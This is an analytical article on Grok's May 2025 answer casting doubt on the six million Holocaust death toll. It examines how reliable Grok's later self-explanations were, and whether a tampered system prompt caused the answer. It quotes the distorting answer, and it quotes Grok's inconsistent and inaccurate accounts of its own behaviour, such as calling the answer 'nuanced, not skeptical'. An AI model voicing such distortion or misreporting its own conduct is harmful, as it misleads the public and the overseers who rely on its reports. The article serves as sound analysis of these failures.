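# Grok's May 2025 answer doubting the Holocaust death toll, and the "programming error" explanation

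## What did Grok say about the Holocaust, and why was it called denial?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. On 15 May 2025 a user of X, the social network that Musk also owns, asked Grok how many Jews Hitler had killed. Grok gave the accepted figure of about six million and then cast doubt on it. Reporters and members of the US Congress called the answer Holocaust denial. A day later, further replies from Grok on X attributed the answer to a "programming error".

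xAI released Grok in November 2023. (The company has since merged into SpaceX and now goes by the name SpaceX Super Intelligence.) Grok has an app of its own, but the Holocaust answer came from the reply bot, the @grok account on X. Anyone can tag the account with a question such as "is this real?", and an AI-written answer appears in public, often in fewer than 450 characters, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* By the spring of 2025 people on X were regularly calling on Grok to settle their arguments, a habit that Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes. So when the bot gets something wrong, everyone reading the thread sees the mistake, and some of them take it for a fact-check.

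The bot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text, including X posts, to predict the next word. Before each user's message, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company in ordinary English. Editing the prompt changes the bot's behavior quickly and without retraining, but the results are hard to foresee. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still just predicting the next word.

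### The week of 14 May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok's reply bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people asked it. The phrase belongs to a false far-right conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people, particularly farmers. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, cite South African police data in which farm attacks affect all racial groups and are mostly motivated by theft. In one of the replies they collected, the bot told a user who had asked how many times HBO had changed its name that it had done so twice since 2020, then added a paragraph about farm attacks. Another user asked for a post by Pope Leo XIV in the language of the video game *Fortnite*, and the bot provided it but brought up South Africa at the end. The digressions stopped within hours, and many of them were deleted.

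Grok posted the Holocaust answer on Thursday 15 May at 14:01 UTC, or 10:01 a.m. in New York. That time comes from the post's identification number, which is cited in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from sixteen members of Congress. X encodes the time of posting in each post's number. Nolan and Smith's article appeared about an hour later. When they asked Grok about "white genocide" that Thursday, it called the claim "widely debunked".

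Futurism (2025) dated the Holocaust question to "over the weekend", which would mean 17 or 18 May, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The Independent's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot blames 'programming error' for Holocaust denial* (2025) and Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) both say Thursday, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) gives the date as 15 May. Rolling Stone, which broke the story, published its article on Friday 16 May, before that weekend.

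xAI put out a statement that Thursday evening, at 6:08 California time by the same reckoning from the post's number. It blamed the South African replies on an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt early on 14 May, and the wording that the press quoted does not mention the Holocaust. On Friday 16 May users asked Grok about its skepticism, and its replies pointed to the same 14 May change. The doubt then disappeared. On Sunday 18 May The Independent reported that Grok was giving the six million figure again and citing "extensive historical evidence", and on 21 May The Decoder found it relying on mainstream academic sources.

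### The wording of the answer

CTech's *Musk's Grok AI doubts Holocaust death toll* has the fullest text of the exchange. Asked "How many Jews did Hitler kill?", Grok first called this a serious question, then said that historical records, "often cited by mainstream sources", claim that Nazi Germany murdered around six million Jews from 1941 to 1945. The number is right, but the framing already weakens it, because Grok says the records "claim" it and describes the sources that cite them as "mainstream", a word rarely used as praise on X.

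Grok then said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", since "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The first reason is hard to reconcile with Grok's previous sentence, because historical records from the period are primary evidence. The second is an insinuation. Grok didn't say who had manipulated the number or how it could be done, and didn't offer a more accurate one. It relied only on the possibility of manipulation, which exists for every statistic.

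Grok ended its answer by calling the scale of the tragedy "undeniable", with "countless lives lost to genocide", and condemning it "unequivocally". That condemnation is relevant to whether the answer was denial. The user had asked for a count, but the ending gave no number.

### Where the six million comes from

Grok was wrong to doubt the death toll, because historians calculated it from an enormous amount of primary evidence. No single Nazi document gives the total, so the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, in *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?*, works from hundreds of thousands of pages of German documents, population studies from before and after the war, and records that Jews and resistance groups made at the time.

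Deaths at the killing centers are the best documented, because the perpetrators recorded the transports there. The Germans set up these five sites to murder Jews with poison gas. About 2.7 million Jews died in them, including roughly a million in the Auschwitz complex and 925,000 at Treblinka. The Germans and their allies killed about 2 million more in mass shootings and related massacres, in over 1,500 cities, towns and villages across occupied eastern Europe. Between 800,000 and a million died in ghettos, labor camps and concentration camps. At least 250,000 died in other violence, such as riots, executions and forced marches. The museum's categories add up to 5.75 to 5.95 million, and the figure for the last category is a minimum.

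German officials themselves began compiling statistics of murdered Jews in 1942 and 1943. In 1945 the US Army captured a copy of one comprehensive study, written for the SS chief Heinrich Himmler, according to *Documenting Numbers of Victims of the Holocaust and Nazi Persecution*, an older page from the museum. Yad Vashem's *Estimated Jewish Losses In The Holocaust* notes that Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportations, put the total at six million. Eichmann was not a "mainstream source" with a political reason to inflate the number.

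The records are incomplete. Once the Germans saw that they were losing, they burned documents and dug up and burned bodies. Futurism therefore went too far when it wrote, in its rebuttal of Grok, that Germany had kept the Nazi archives in their totality. Because of these gaps, historians check the surviving documents against population figures.

Greece shows how the check works. Yad Vashem, the Holocaust remembrance center in Jerusalem, starts from 77,380 Jews in Greece in 1940. The occupiers deported over 62,000 of them, and some 2,000 of those were back in Greece by 1947, so about 60,000 deportees must have died. The country had 10,230 Jews in 1947, including those who had returned, which leaves around 7,000 people unaccounted for. Some probably died as forced laborers or partisans, and others may have survived and gone elsewhere. Yad Vashem therefore puts the Greek losses at 60,000 to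 67,000.

For small, well-documented communities the result is nearly exact (762 dead in Norway). Most of the uncertainty lies in Poland, with 2.9 to 3 million dead, and the Soviet Union, with 1 to 1.1 million. Borders there moved, and huge numbers of people fled. Even so, the minimum and maximum for the whole of Europe differ by less than 5 percent. Yad Vashem sets its own tally beside those of earlier scholars:

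| Estimate | Jewish victims | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Raul Hilberg (1985) | 5,100,000 | Populations as of 1937, plus a separate count by camp, ghetto and killing site |
| Yad Vashem's tally | 5,596,000 to 5,860,000 | Country-by-country work by specialists |
| Jacob Robinson (1972) | 5,820,960 | Sum of wartime reports on ghettos, camps and massacres |
| Jacob Lestchinsky | 5,957,000 | Populations as of 1939 |

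The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), a body of member countries that promotes Holocaust education and research, gives similar figures. Its *Understanding Holocaust Distortion* (2021) puts scholarly estimates at 5.3 to 6.2 million, with 5.7 million the figure most experts accept. Hilberg's estimate is a little below that range. PHDN, a website that archives material from the Holocaust History Project, quotes a wider range of 4.2 to 7 million.

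The disagreement among scholars does not justify Grok's skepticism. They differ over questions such as which year's population to start from, how to treat refugees who crossed a border, and whether to include people who died indirectly or by suicide, but they all work from the evidence that Grok said was missing. Hilberg, whose total is the lowest in the table, reached it by two separate methods. Grok could have followed him and answered "about 5.1 million, on a strict count", which would have been defensible. PHDN compares the range of Holocaust estimates with that for the 1900 hurricane in Galveston, Texas, where estimates of the dead run from 6,000 to 12,000. That range is proportionally far wider than the one in the table, and it gives no reason to suspect that somebody made the deaths up.

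Yad Vashem has also counted victims by name, which involves no estimating. By November 2025, six months after Grok's answer, it had identified five million of them after seven decades of work, The Algemeiner's *Names of 5 Million of 6 Million Jews Killed in Holocaust* (2025) reported. About a million remain unnamed, and many of them probably always will.

### Denial or distortion?

Czopek called the skepticism "unfounded Holocaust denialism", and Futurism described it as close to a textbook case. The Decoder used a milder word, "relativization". The Independent and the members of Congress cited the US State Department's definition of denial, which, according to The Independent, includes "gross minimisation" of the number of victims. The letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office called Grok's answer a "blatant instance" of denial under that definition.

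The wording they rely on also appears in IHRA's *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion*. IHRA's member countries, including the United States, adopted that text on 10 October 2013, the date Czopek's source list gives for the State Department's page. The American government still promotes it. In *On the Dangers of Holocaust Distortion and Denial*, Germain (2026), speaking as US Special Envoy for Holocaust Issues, urged other states to use it. But the text treats denial and distortion separately. It describes denial as discourse that denies "the historical reality and the extent of the extermination", and specifically "any attempt to claim that the Holocaust/Shoah did not take place". It lists "gross minimization of the number of the victims", against reliable sources, as a form of distortion.

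On the narrow reading, Grok's answer was not denial. It called the Holocaust a genocide and condemned it. It did not question the gas chambers, the shootings or the Nazis' intent, the points on which the definition treats even "calling into doubt" as possible denial.

There is still a serious case for calling the answer denial. The definition covers the extent of the murder as well as its reality, and Grok doubted the extent. The definition also includes accusing Jews of exaggerating the Holocaust for political or financial gain. Grok's line about numbers and "political narratives" is very close to that accusation, though it doesn't name Jews, and many readers on X would infer who was meant. The technique is also familiar. Friedrichs, writing for the Vancouver Holocaust Education Centre, describes how deniers present the differences between historians' totals as "proof" that the figure is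 propaganda.

"Distortion" nevertheless fits the whole answer better. In IHRA's 2021 guide, distortion means accepting parts of the Holocaust as fact and then excusing, minimizing or misrepresenting it. Grok's answer followed that structure, giving the figure, then doubting it, then condemning the genocide. The entry on "gross minimization" is a looser match than the press coverage implied, because IHRA's example is a claim that the victims numbered several million fewer than six million, and Grok proposed no lower number. But the guide's list of forms of distortion is open-ended. According to the guide, some distortion also comes from ignorance, so the term can apply to a chatbot's answer without settling whether Grok intended anything.

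None of this excuses the answer. Germain observes that outright denial can be easy to identify, while distortion is often subtler. IHRA's guide suggests that distortion may now be the bigger problem, partly because it lends legitimacy to denial. Most people who read in a chatbot's answer that the Holocaust never happened would conclude that the chatbot was broken. They would have much less reason to think so if the answer started with the right death toll and ended with a condemnation of genocide.

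## Who called it a "programming error", and can that account be trusted?

The phrase "programming error" comes from Grok's replies on X. xAI didn't use it in its statement about Grok's South Africa replies, and Grok's explanation of the Holocaust answer goes well beyond anything the company is known to have said. Many news reports treated Grok's explanation and xAI's statement as one account.

### What xAI said

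The technology site VentureBeat printed xAI's statement in full. xAI dated the "unauthorized modification" of the reply bot's prompt to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against xAI's "internal policies and core values". The rest of the statement is about new safeguards. xAI did not name the political topic or mention the Holocaust.

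xAI's statement on Thursday evening also described an incident that had happened "yesterday", meaning Wednesday. (Some reports, and the copy embedded in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, date the statement to 16 May because it was already Friday in Europe.) Grok had posted the Holocaust answer about eleven hours before the statement, but the press hadn't reported it yet, and xAI may not have known about it.

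The company's silence on Thursday is therefore weak evidence, but its later silence is stronger evidence. On 19 May The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the Holocaust answer was related to the change. In a July review of Grok's failures, Czopek connected the statement only to the "white genocide" replies and gave no company explanation for the Holocaust answer. Neither xAI nor Musk appears to have made the link publicly, although Musk posts on X so often that a reply making it could have gone unreported.

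Some reports nevertheless attribute the explanation to xAI. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, xAI blamed the Holocaust answer on the unauthorized change, but the article quotes no statement saying so. BOOM's *xAI Blames Glitch After Grok Echoes Holocaust, Far-Right Conspiracies* attributes the explanation to xAI in the headline but to Grok in the first sentence. The confusion is understandable because xAI sometimes speaks through the @grok account. In July 2025 it used the account to apologize for a later run of antisemitic posts, according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025).

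xAI didn't blame a "rogue employee" either. Its only mention of employees is in a promise to ensure that they "can't modify the prompt without review". Whoever made the change got around the company's existing review process, so an insider is the obvious suspect. But Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed out that xAI had avoided saying it was an employee. (Gizmodo guessed that it might have been Musk, while admitting that it had no proof.) CTech was therefore wrong to report that xAI had blamed a "disgruntled employee", though it correctly credited the Holocaust explanation to Grok. The mistake may go back to February 2025, when an xAI engineer did publicly blame an employee for an earlier prompt change.

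### What Grok said

From Friday 16 May Grok gave several explanations of the Holocaust answer, which Mediaite, The Independent and Futurism quoted. They compare badly with xAI's statement and with the answer itself:

| Grok's explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|
| An "unauthorized change" made it "question mainstream narratives" | xAI confirmed an unauthorized change, but described it as a directive on one political topic |
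| xAI had called the change "a rogue employee's action" | xAI's statement contains no such claim |
| The answer was "nuanced, not skeptical" | The answer includes the words "I'm skeptical of these figures" |
| Grok had "noted academic debate on exact figures", which was "misinterpreted" | The answer mentions no academic debate, only numbers "manipulated for political narratives" |

The explanations are also inconsistent with each other. If an unauthorized change had pushed Grok into an error, there would be no reason to defend the answer as nuanced. And deliberately editing a prompt without permission is not a programming error or a "technical glitch", another phrase from the same post. The reply with "nuanced, not skeptical" ended with "I'm skeptical of claims without solid evidence", which nearly repeats the doubt expressed in the original answer.

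Grok's accounts of the South African replies had shifted in the same way. On 14 May it told one user that it was "instructed to accept" white genocide "as real". Engadget reported that Grok answered no when CNBC asked whether its makers had programmed it to promote the idea. A later reply, preserved in The Present Age (2025), attributed the episode to an "over-weighted subset of training data" and ruled out a "deliberate directive from xAI". That contradicts xAI's statement that the change "directed" the bot. By Thursday night Grok was telling users that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts".

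Grok also gave inconsistent answers about who was responsible. When Marlow Stern of Rolling Stone asked whether the rogue employee was Musk, Grok said it "highly" doubted that, since the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". When the AI expert David Caswell asked who might have changed the prompt, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" person.

### How the bot produces an explanation

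When a user asked Grok on Friday why it had doubted the death toll, the model had no way to look up the reason. It predicted a reply from a block of text containing the system prompt, the user's question, probably some of the thread above it, and perhaps search results. It could not access xAI's records of who changed which prompt and when, unless the company put that information into the text. The model also kept no trace of the computation behind Thursday's answer. At most it had the wording of that answer, which anyone on X could read.

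This is true of language models in general. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations (models' own accounts of why they gave an answer), argues that models generate these explanations by the same process as any other prediction, without information about the process itself.

When Grok searches the web, it can repeat what it finds about itself. Its reply about over-weighted training data linked to Business Insider and NDTV stories about its own behavior, a strong sign that it had retrieved news about itself. xAI later confirmed that a newer model, Grok 4, had done this. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company explained that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI then added a line to the prompt telling the model that outside sources on its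 identity or behavior "cannot be trusted".

By Friday 16 May, the main parts of an explanation for the Holocaust answer were public. xAI had disclosed the unauthorized change and its date, and Grok's own posts had attributed the change to a rogue employee. The phrase about questioning "mainstream narratives" resembles an instruction that Grok had quoted to the researcher Zeynep Tufekci that week, presenting it as the wording of the change. Grok probably combined these details into a plausible cause that nobody had established. This is an inference, because xAI has not published what the bot retrieved.

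### How accurately do models explain themselves?

One way to test a model's account of its own answer is to plant a cause, let it change the answer, and then ask the model why it answered that way. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked for lists in which one name almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that name out. This usually worked. With Qwen3-235B, the largest of the Qwen models they tested, the share of lists that included the expected name fell from nearly 100 percent to about 8 percent.

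The researchers asked the models 30,000 follow-up questions about why the name was missing. When the planted reason was extreme (hatred of humans), the models disclosed it in 1 to 18 percent of cases, depending on the model. When it sounded respectable, such as pseudoscientific groups having co-opted Einstein's name, they disclosed it in 14 to 71 percent. When they didn't disclose the planted reason, they tended to make up an unrelated one, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields.

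None of these models was Grok, and a planted thought differs from an edited system prompt. Still, their task was easier than Grok's because the cause was a sentence in their own reasoning from the same conversation. Users were asking Grok about the previous day, after xAI had restored the old prompt.

Direct questions can also produce false reports. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, hid hints in questions across more than 9,000 tests of 11 models. The models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, but said they had noticed them when asked. When Mehta required them to report hints, however, they also reported hints that didn't exist. Asking Grok why it was skeptical, the day after xAI announced an unauthorized change, practically prompts it to name that change.

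A frank tone doesn't guarantee that an account is reliable either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Grok 4.5, a much later version, was right 35 percent of the time, no better than guessing, though its average stated confidence was 73 percent. DeepSeek V4 did worst and was the most confident, yet after Lee revealed the right answers, 68 of its 114 explanations mentioned its own stereotyping. Three short texts provide very little evidence about models in general, but the result is a good reason not to treat Grok's "that incident was an error" as insight.

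### The August 2025 suspension

Three months after the Holocaust answer, Musk dismissed an explanation Grok had given about itself. X suspended the @grok account on 11 August 2025, for less than half an hour according to users. When people asked Grok why, it gave at least three answers, which Gizmodo (2025) collected. It attributed the suspension to "inappropriate posts" that xAI had since removed. In screenshots that Gizmodo could not verify, it said X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. It also denied that the suspension had happened, calling the story "likely misinformation".

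AFP also reported the Gaza explanation, and its reporter got a longer version from Grok. In that version, a July update had loosened Grok's filters, its blunter answers had then set off hate speech flags, and "Musk and xAI are censoring me". X and xAI gave no official reason for the suspension. Musk called it "just a dumb error" and added that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

Musk had an obvious interest in dismissing an explanation that accused him of censorship, and "a dumb error" is hardly a full account. But he was right about what Grok could know, and the same reasoning applies to its replies in May. Unlike the censorship claim, Grok's explanation in May was convenient for xAI, and the company apparently did not correct it.

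### When a self-explanation is right

Models' explanations of themselves do carry some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model might read a patient's profile, decide whether the patient had heart disease, and explain its decision. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, both with and without the explanation.

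The explanations improved predictions for every model tested. Mayne and colleagues measure the gain as a share of the possible improvement. If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Models' own explanations also improved predictions more than those written by other, stronger models, which suggests that models have some real access to their own workings. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all the predicting models got the next case wrong. In one of these, GPT-5.2 let a car go straight on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

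This is the best evidence for taking self-explanations seriously, but it gives little support to Grok's. Those models' explanations came with their decisions and described how they weighed the facts in front of them, while Grok's was about an event inside a company.

A chatbot can get even that right if the relevant fact is in the text it receives. The most likely example is Grok's remark on 14 May that it was "instructed to accept" white genocide as real. If the changed prompt was still in use, the model could repeat the instruction from it, and xAI's statement the next day broadly supported Grok's remark. Hao and colleagues saw something similar in a small side test. When they put the planted hint in the user's message instead of the model's reasoning, the model correctly attributed the missing name to the user's request.

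Grok's replies on Friday were partly right, because there had been an unauthorized change on 14 May, as xAI had already said publicly. Grok's agreement is not further evidence of the change, since it could have repeated a false statement just as easily. Grok also claimed that the change had caused the Holocaust answer, but no known statement from xAI supports that.

The claim could still be true, but confirming it would take an experiment. According to an account that Willison (2025) also reproduced, xAI ran such experiments after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, testing the bot's instructions to find which ones were responsible. It identified three lines, including one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI does not appear to have published a comparable test for the Holocaust answer.

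## Could the "white genocide" instruction have caused the Holocaust answer?

The instruction could have caused the Holocaust answer, but it probably wasn't the direct cause. The evidence for it is that the answer's wording resembles an instruction that Grok may have made up. Grok also gave the answer after xAI had apparently reversed the 14 May change. Grok's ordinary system prompt, which instructed it to be "extremely skeptical", is a simpler explanation.

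### The instruction that Grok gave Tufekci

On Wednesday 14 May Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, questioned Grok about its instructions. Grok replied with what it called the "verbatim instruction" from its system prompt, and she posted a screenshot. The text, which Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* reproduces, has four sentences:

- When responding to queries, Grok must accept "white genocide" in South Africa as real, and treat farm attacks and the anti-apartheid chant "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated.
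- It must acknowledge that the issue is complex, but reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated".
- It must "highlight the need for more primary data" and remain "skeptical of mainstream narratives that dismiss these claims".
- It must not condone or support violence or genocide.

According to The Independent, Tufekci suggested that someone at xAI had wanted a narrow answer to questions about racial violence in South Africa but had "messed up the first four words" of the instruction, "When responding to queries". If the sentence had specified which queries, Grok might have kept to the subject. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, also suspected a mistake. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that someone had apparently "hard-coded" a response that then came up far more often than intended.

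The text doesn't fit Tufekci's hypothesis very well. The sentence after the opening asks for the digressions "even if the query is unrelated", so a badly written opening isn't needed to explain them. Either the writer wanted the digressions, or Grok added that phrase to account for behavior that everyone on X could see.

Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* reports that Tufekci herself warned that Grok might have hallucinated the text, inventing the wording and presenting it as fact. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought that the wording wasn't real but that Grok had pieced together roughly what had happened. Grok could have done so from X posts and news reports about its own behavior, which it cited when CNBC questioned it that Wednesday. It concluded that it "appears I was instructed" to discuss the topic, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI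 chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). If Grok could read the instruction in its prompt, it wouldn't have needed news reports to infer it.

The opening sentence of the text has some support, because it closely matches what Grok told several other users, that it had been instructed to accept white genocide as real and "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. But the Holocaust answer would have to come from the line about primary data and mainstream narratives, which those replies don't mention. Grok gave Nolan and Smith the opposite account, saying that it was "designed to be skeptical of all narratives and to seek primary evidence" and that the South Africa instruction had conflicted with this design.

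### How closely the wording matches

After reversing the change, xAI published the approved system prompt on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The table compares the Holocaust answer with both texts.

| Holocaust answer | Instruction that Grok gave Tufekci | Approved prompt, lines quoted in the press |
|---|---|---|
| "without primary evidence" | "the need for more primary data" | None |
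| "I'm skeptical of these figures" | "remaining skeptical" | "You are extremely skeptical" |
| "mainstream sources" | "mainstream narratives" | "mainstream authority or media" |
| "genocide, which I unequivocally condemn" | "Do not condone or support violence or genocide" | None |
| "numbers can be manipulated" | None | None |

Tufekci's text is a closer match, including in its order, with a complaint about missing primary material followed by a rejection of genocide. The Decoder thought it possible that Grok had accidentally applied a general skepticism of mainstream narratives to the Holocaust, and The Independent took a similar view.

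An instruction about one topic can easily affect answers about another, because the whole system prompt stays in effect when the subject changes. In Tufekci's text, only the words "that dismiss these claims" limit the skepticism to South Africa. A model can give those words too little weight, especially when the user asks about another genocide.

*Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* (2025), an article by computer scientists in Talking Points Memo, reports that independent researchers produced replies similar to Grok's by adding a short instruction before users' questions. The instruction told the model to treat the claims of white genocide as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". This supports the idea that a brief edit can affect answers on unrelated topics such as baseball. However, the researchers' instruction, as quoted, contains nothing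 about skepticism or primary data, so Grok's digressions about white genocide don't show that the real change contained such a line. Nobody appears to have tested the Holocaust question in the same way.

Grok's replies about South Africa follow much the same pattern as the Holocaust answer, and they are better evidence of a connection because they don't depend on Tufekci's screenshot. One reply, quoted by Hip-Hop Wired, included the phrases "skeptical of both sides" and "mainstream sources can downplay real fears", along with a statement that violence of any kind is wrong. The reply about HBO gave "sources can be biased" as the reason for skepticism.

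But the shared pattern doesn't show that the answers had the same cause. The same model wrote the South Africa replies, the text it gave Tufekci and the Holocaust answer within about a day, so some repeated phrasing is expected. If the approved prompt already contained its line about skepticism on 14 May, that line could have shaped all of them. Grok also used the exact phrase "primary evidence" when it described its normal design to Nolan and Smith. Almost any chatbot would condemn genocide when asked about the Holocaust.

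### The timing

Grok's digressions about "white genocide" lasted only a few hours on Wednesday 14 May, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). The Associated Press reported that xAI made its fixes that day.

The post's ID number gives a much more exact time for the Holocaust answer, 14:01 UTC on Thursday. Dividing the number by 2²² (4,194,304), dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. The answer was posted at 7:01 a.m. in California, almost 28 hours after the change and seven hours after Wednesday had ended. If the Associated Press is right that xAI fixed the prompt on Wednesday, the fix came before the answer.

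The answer also doesn't mention South Africa, which suggests that the changed prompt was no longer active on Thursday morning. Golbeck had posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got a reply about white genocide. "It doesn't even really matter what you were saying to Grok," she said. If the changed prompt had still been active, a question about a genocide should have been at least as likely as a dog show photo to produce such a reply.

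This evidence isn't conclusive. xAI said to the minute when the change began but not when it ended, and the digressions could have stopped before the whole change was removed. For example, an engineer might have deleted the sentences about South Africa and left the one about mainstream narratives. That would explain why Grok expressed skepticism on Thursday without bringing up South Africa, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

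Fraser's theory also makes the word "reversed" less clear. He suspected that xAI had given the instruction to bring up white genocide to a separate model, rather than adding a crude line to Grok's main system prompt. In his account, this model had access to web and X searches and wrote a "Post Analysis" for each question, which Grok then received along with the user's post. Tangermann, in *Elon Musk's AI Bot Doesn't Believe In Timothée Chalamet*, quotes a reply about barium and indium that seems to fit this theory, in which Grok dismissed a "provided analysis on South African issues" as irrelevant to the question. So material about South Africa may have kept reaching the bot after it had stopped repeating it. However, Tangermann doesn't say when Grok posted the reply, and xAI said the change was to the reply bot's prompt.

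### The approved prompt

The approved prompt could have produced the Holocaust answer even if the "white genocide" instruction had no effect on other topics, because its instructions to be skeptical applied to every subject. Newsday quotes two of the instructions that were on GitHub on Thursday, "You are extremely skeptical" and a line telling the bot not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". TechYes adds that the prompt told Grok to stick to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", and that the results it received, described as a first-pass internet search, "are NOT your beliefs".

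These lines account for the odd structure of the Holocaust answer. Grok first reported what the sources "claim", as if summarizing search results, and then gave its own view of them, starting with "However, I'm skeptical". A model told that its search results are not its beliefs, and that it is extremely skeptical, could easily write an answer like that. The instructions against blind deference are reasonable advice for a person, who would check the evidence, but a chatbot writing a short post can sound skeptical without checking anything.

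Grok's answers on harmless subjects also contained this kind of doubt. Mike Isaac of the New York Times noticed that when someone asked about the actor Timothée Chalamet's career, Grok wrote that "mainstream sources" push "narratives that may not reflect the full truth". In the reply about barium and indium, it wrote that it was "skeptical of mainstream sources" and lacked "direct data" on how the elements got their names. Tangermann presents these replies as evidence that the problem continued after xAI's statement on Thursday. If it did, they are the best evidence that the approved prompt was the cause, since an instruction about South Africa that xAI had already removed could hardly explain them.

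The skeptical wording could have affected the Holocaust answer only if xAI had already added it, and the evidence on timing is loose. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) dated the warning about mainstream authority and media to an update "two months ago", which could mean shortly before or shortly after 14 May. The Decoder reported that xAI had restored the previous version of the prompt, which would mean the wording predated the change. If xAI instead added it while repairing the prompt on Wednesday, it was already in place for the Holocaust answer. It would have come too late only if xAI added it on Thursday, between the answer at 7:01 a.m. and the publication of the prompt that evening.

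Musk had a motive to ask for such wording. On 10 May Grok defended The Atlantic and the BBC as credible sources, in posts that IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI or Responsible Chatbot?* (2025) reproduces. Musk replied, "This is embarrassing." Harrison Dupré's *Why Elon Musk Is Furious and Publicly Raging at His Own AI* places the exchange on that weekend, but Social Media Today dates Musk's reply to Tuesday, 13 May. Social Media Today inferred that Grok's line about manipulated numbers resulted from this complaint and was unrelated to the unauthorized change. The sequence is suggestive, but neither Musk nor xAI is known to have confirmed this link.

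The main objection to blaming the approved prompt is that Grok gave normal answers about the Holocaust on 18 and 21 May. If that prompt caused the doubt and was still in use, Grok should have expressed doubt again. This objection doesn't apply to the 14 May change, which was no longer in effect by then.

The objection has some force, but a few normal answers are a poor test. If the prompt produced doubt about the death toll in one answer out of ten, five answers would all be normal 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Conditions had also changed. By 18 May, a web search for Grok and the Holocaust would have turned up articles condemning its earlier answer, and reading them would strongly cue a bot to give the accepted figure. xAI may also have made a further fix without announcing it. The normal answers are therefore evidence that the approved prompt doesn't cause doubt every time, but they don't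 rule out that it does so occasionally.

### The thread, chance and training

The user's question was neutral, so its wording probably didn't provoke the doubt. But the reply bot can also take in the surrounding posts. ITC.ua (2025), citing Rolling Stone, says the user had posted a photo of Hitler with the question and that the post was later deleted. If posts higher in the thread disputed the death toll, Grok may have adopted their tone. None of the press reports describes such posts.

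Chance certainly played some part. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. On 14 May many people got nearly identical points about South Africa, which is why Golbeck was confident that someone had put them there. The coverage of the Holocaust doubt relies on a single answer to a direct question, which shows that Grok could produce it but not how often it did.

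Some of the answer's content probably came from Grok's training. Neither prompt, as quoted, mentions manipulated numbers, so that argument must have come from somewhere else. Mahadevan told Czopek that the X posts in Grok's training data can be full of misinformation and conspiracy theories. An instruction to be skeptical doesn't supply phrases for disputing the six million figure, but Holocaust deniers have written plenty of them.

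Training alone is a weaker explanation for the timing, since a doubt built into the model probably wouldn't disappear within days. But xAI could have altered the model itself. The Decoder described tests from April in which Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softened even though, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed, which suggested other controls such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Grok's answer to Mediaite was that a fine-tuning update had caused the South Africa replies, but xAI blamed the prompt in its statement.

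The evidence favors the explanation that the approved prompt led Grok to doubt the death toll, using an argument it had learned in training, and that chance determined which answer included that argument. The 14 May change could still have been the cause if xAI removed only part of it on Wednesday. The two explanations are also not completely separate, because a prompt that already demanded extreme skepticism would have strengthened the effect of any further instruction against mainstream narratives.

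### How to settle it

xAI could test these explanations directly. It would need the version of Grok that was running that week and three prompts: the approved one, the same prompt without the skeptical lines, and the one from 14 May. It would then put the question to each several hundred times, with the original photo, thread and search results, and count the answers that doubted the death toll. If 300 answers under one prompt contained no doubt at all, the true rate would very probably be below 1 percent, since at 1 percent a run of 300 normal answers would happen only about 5 percent of the time.

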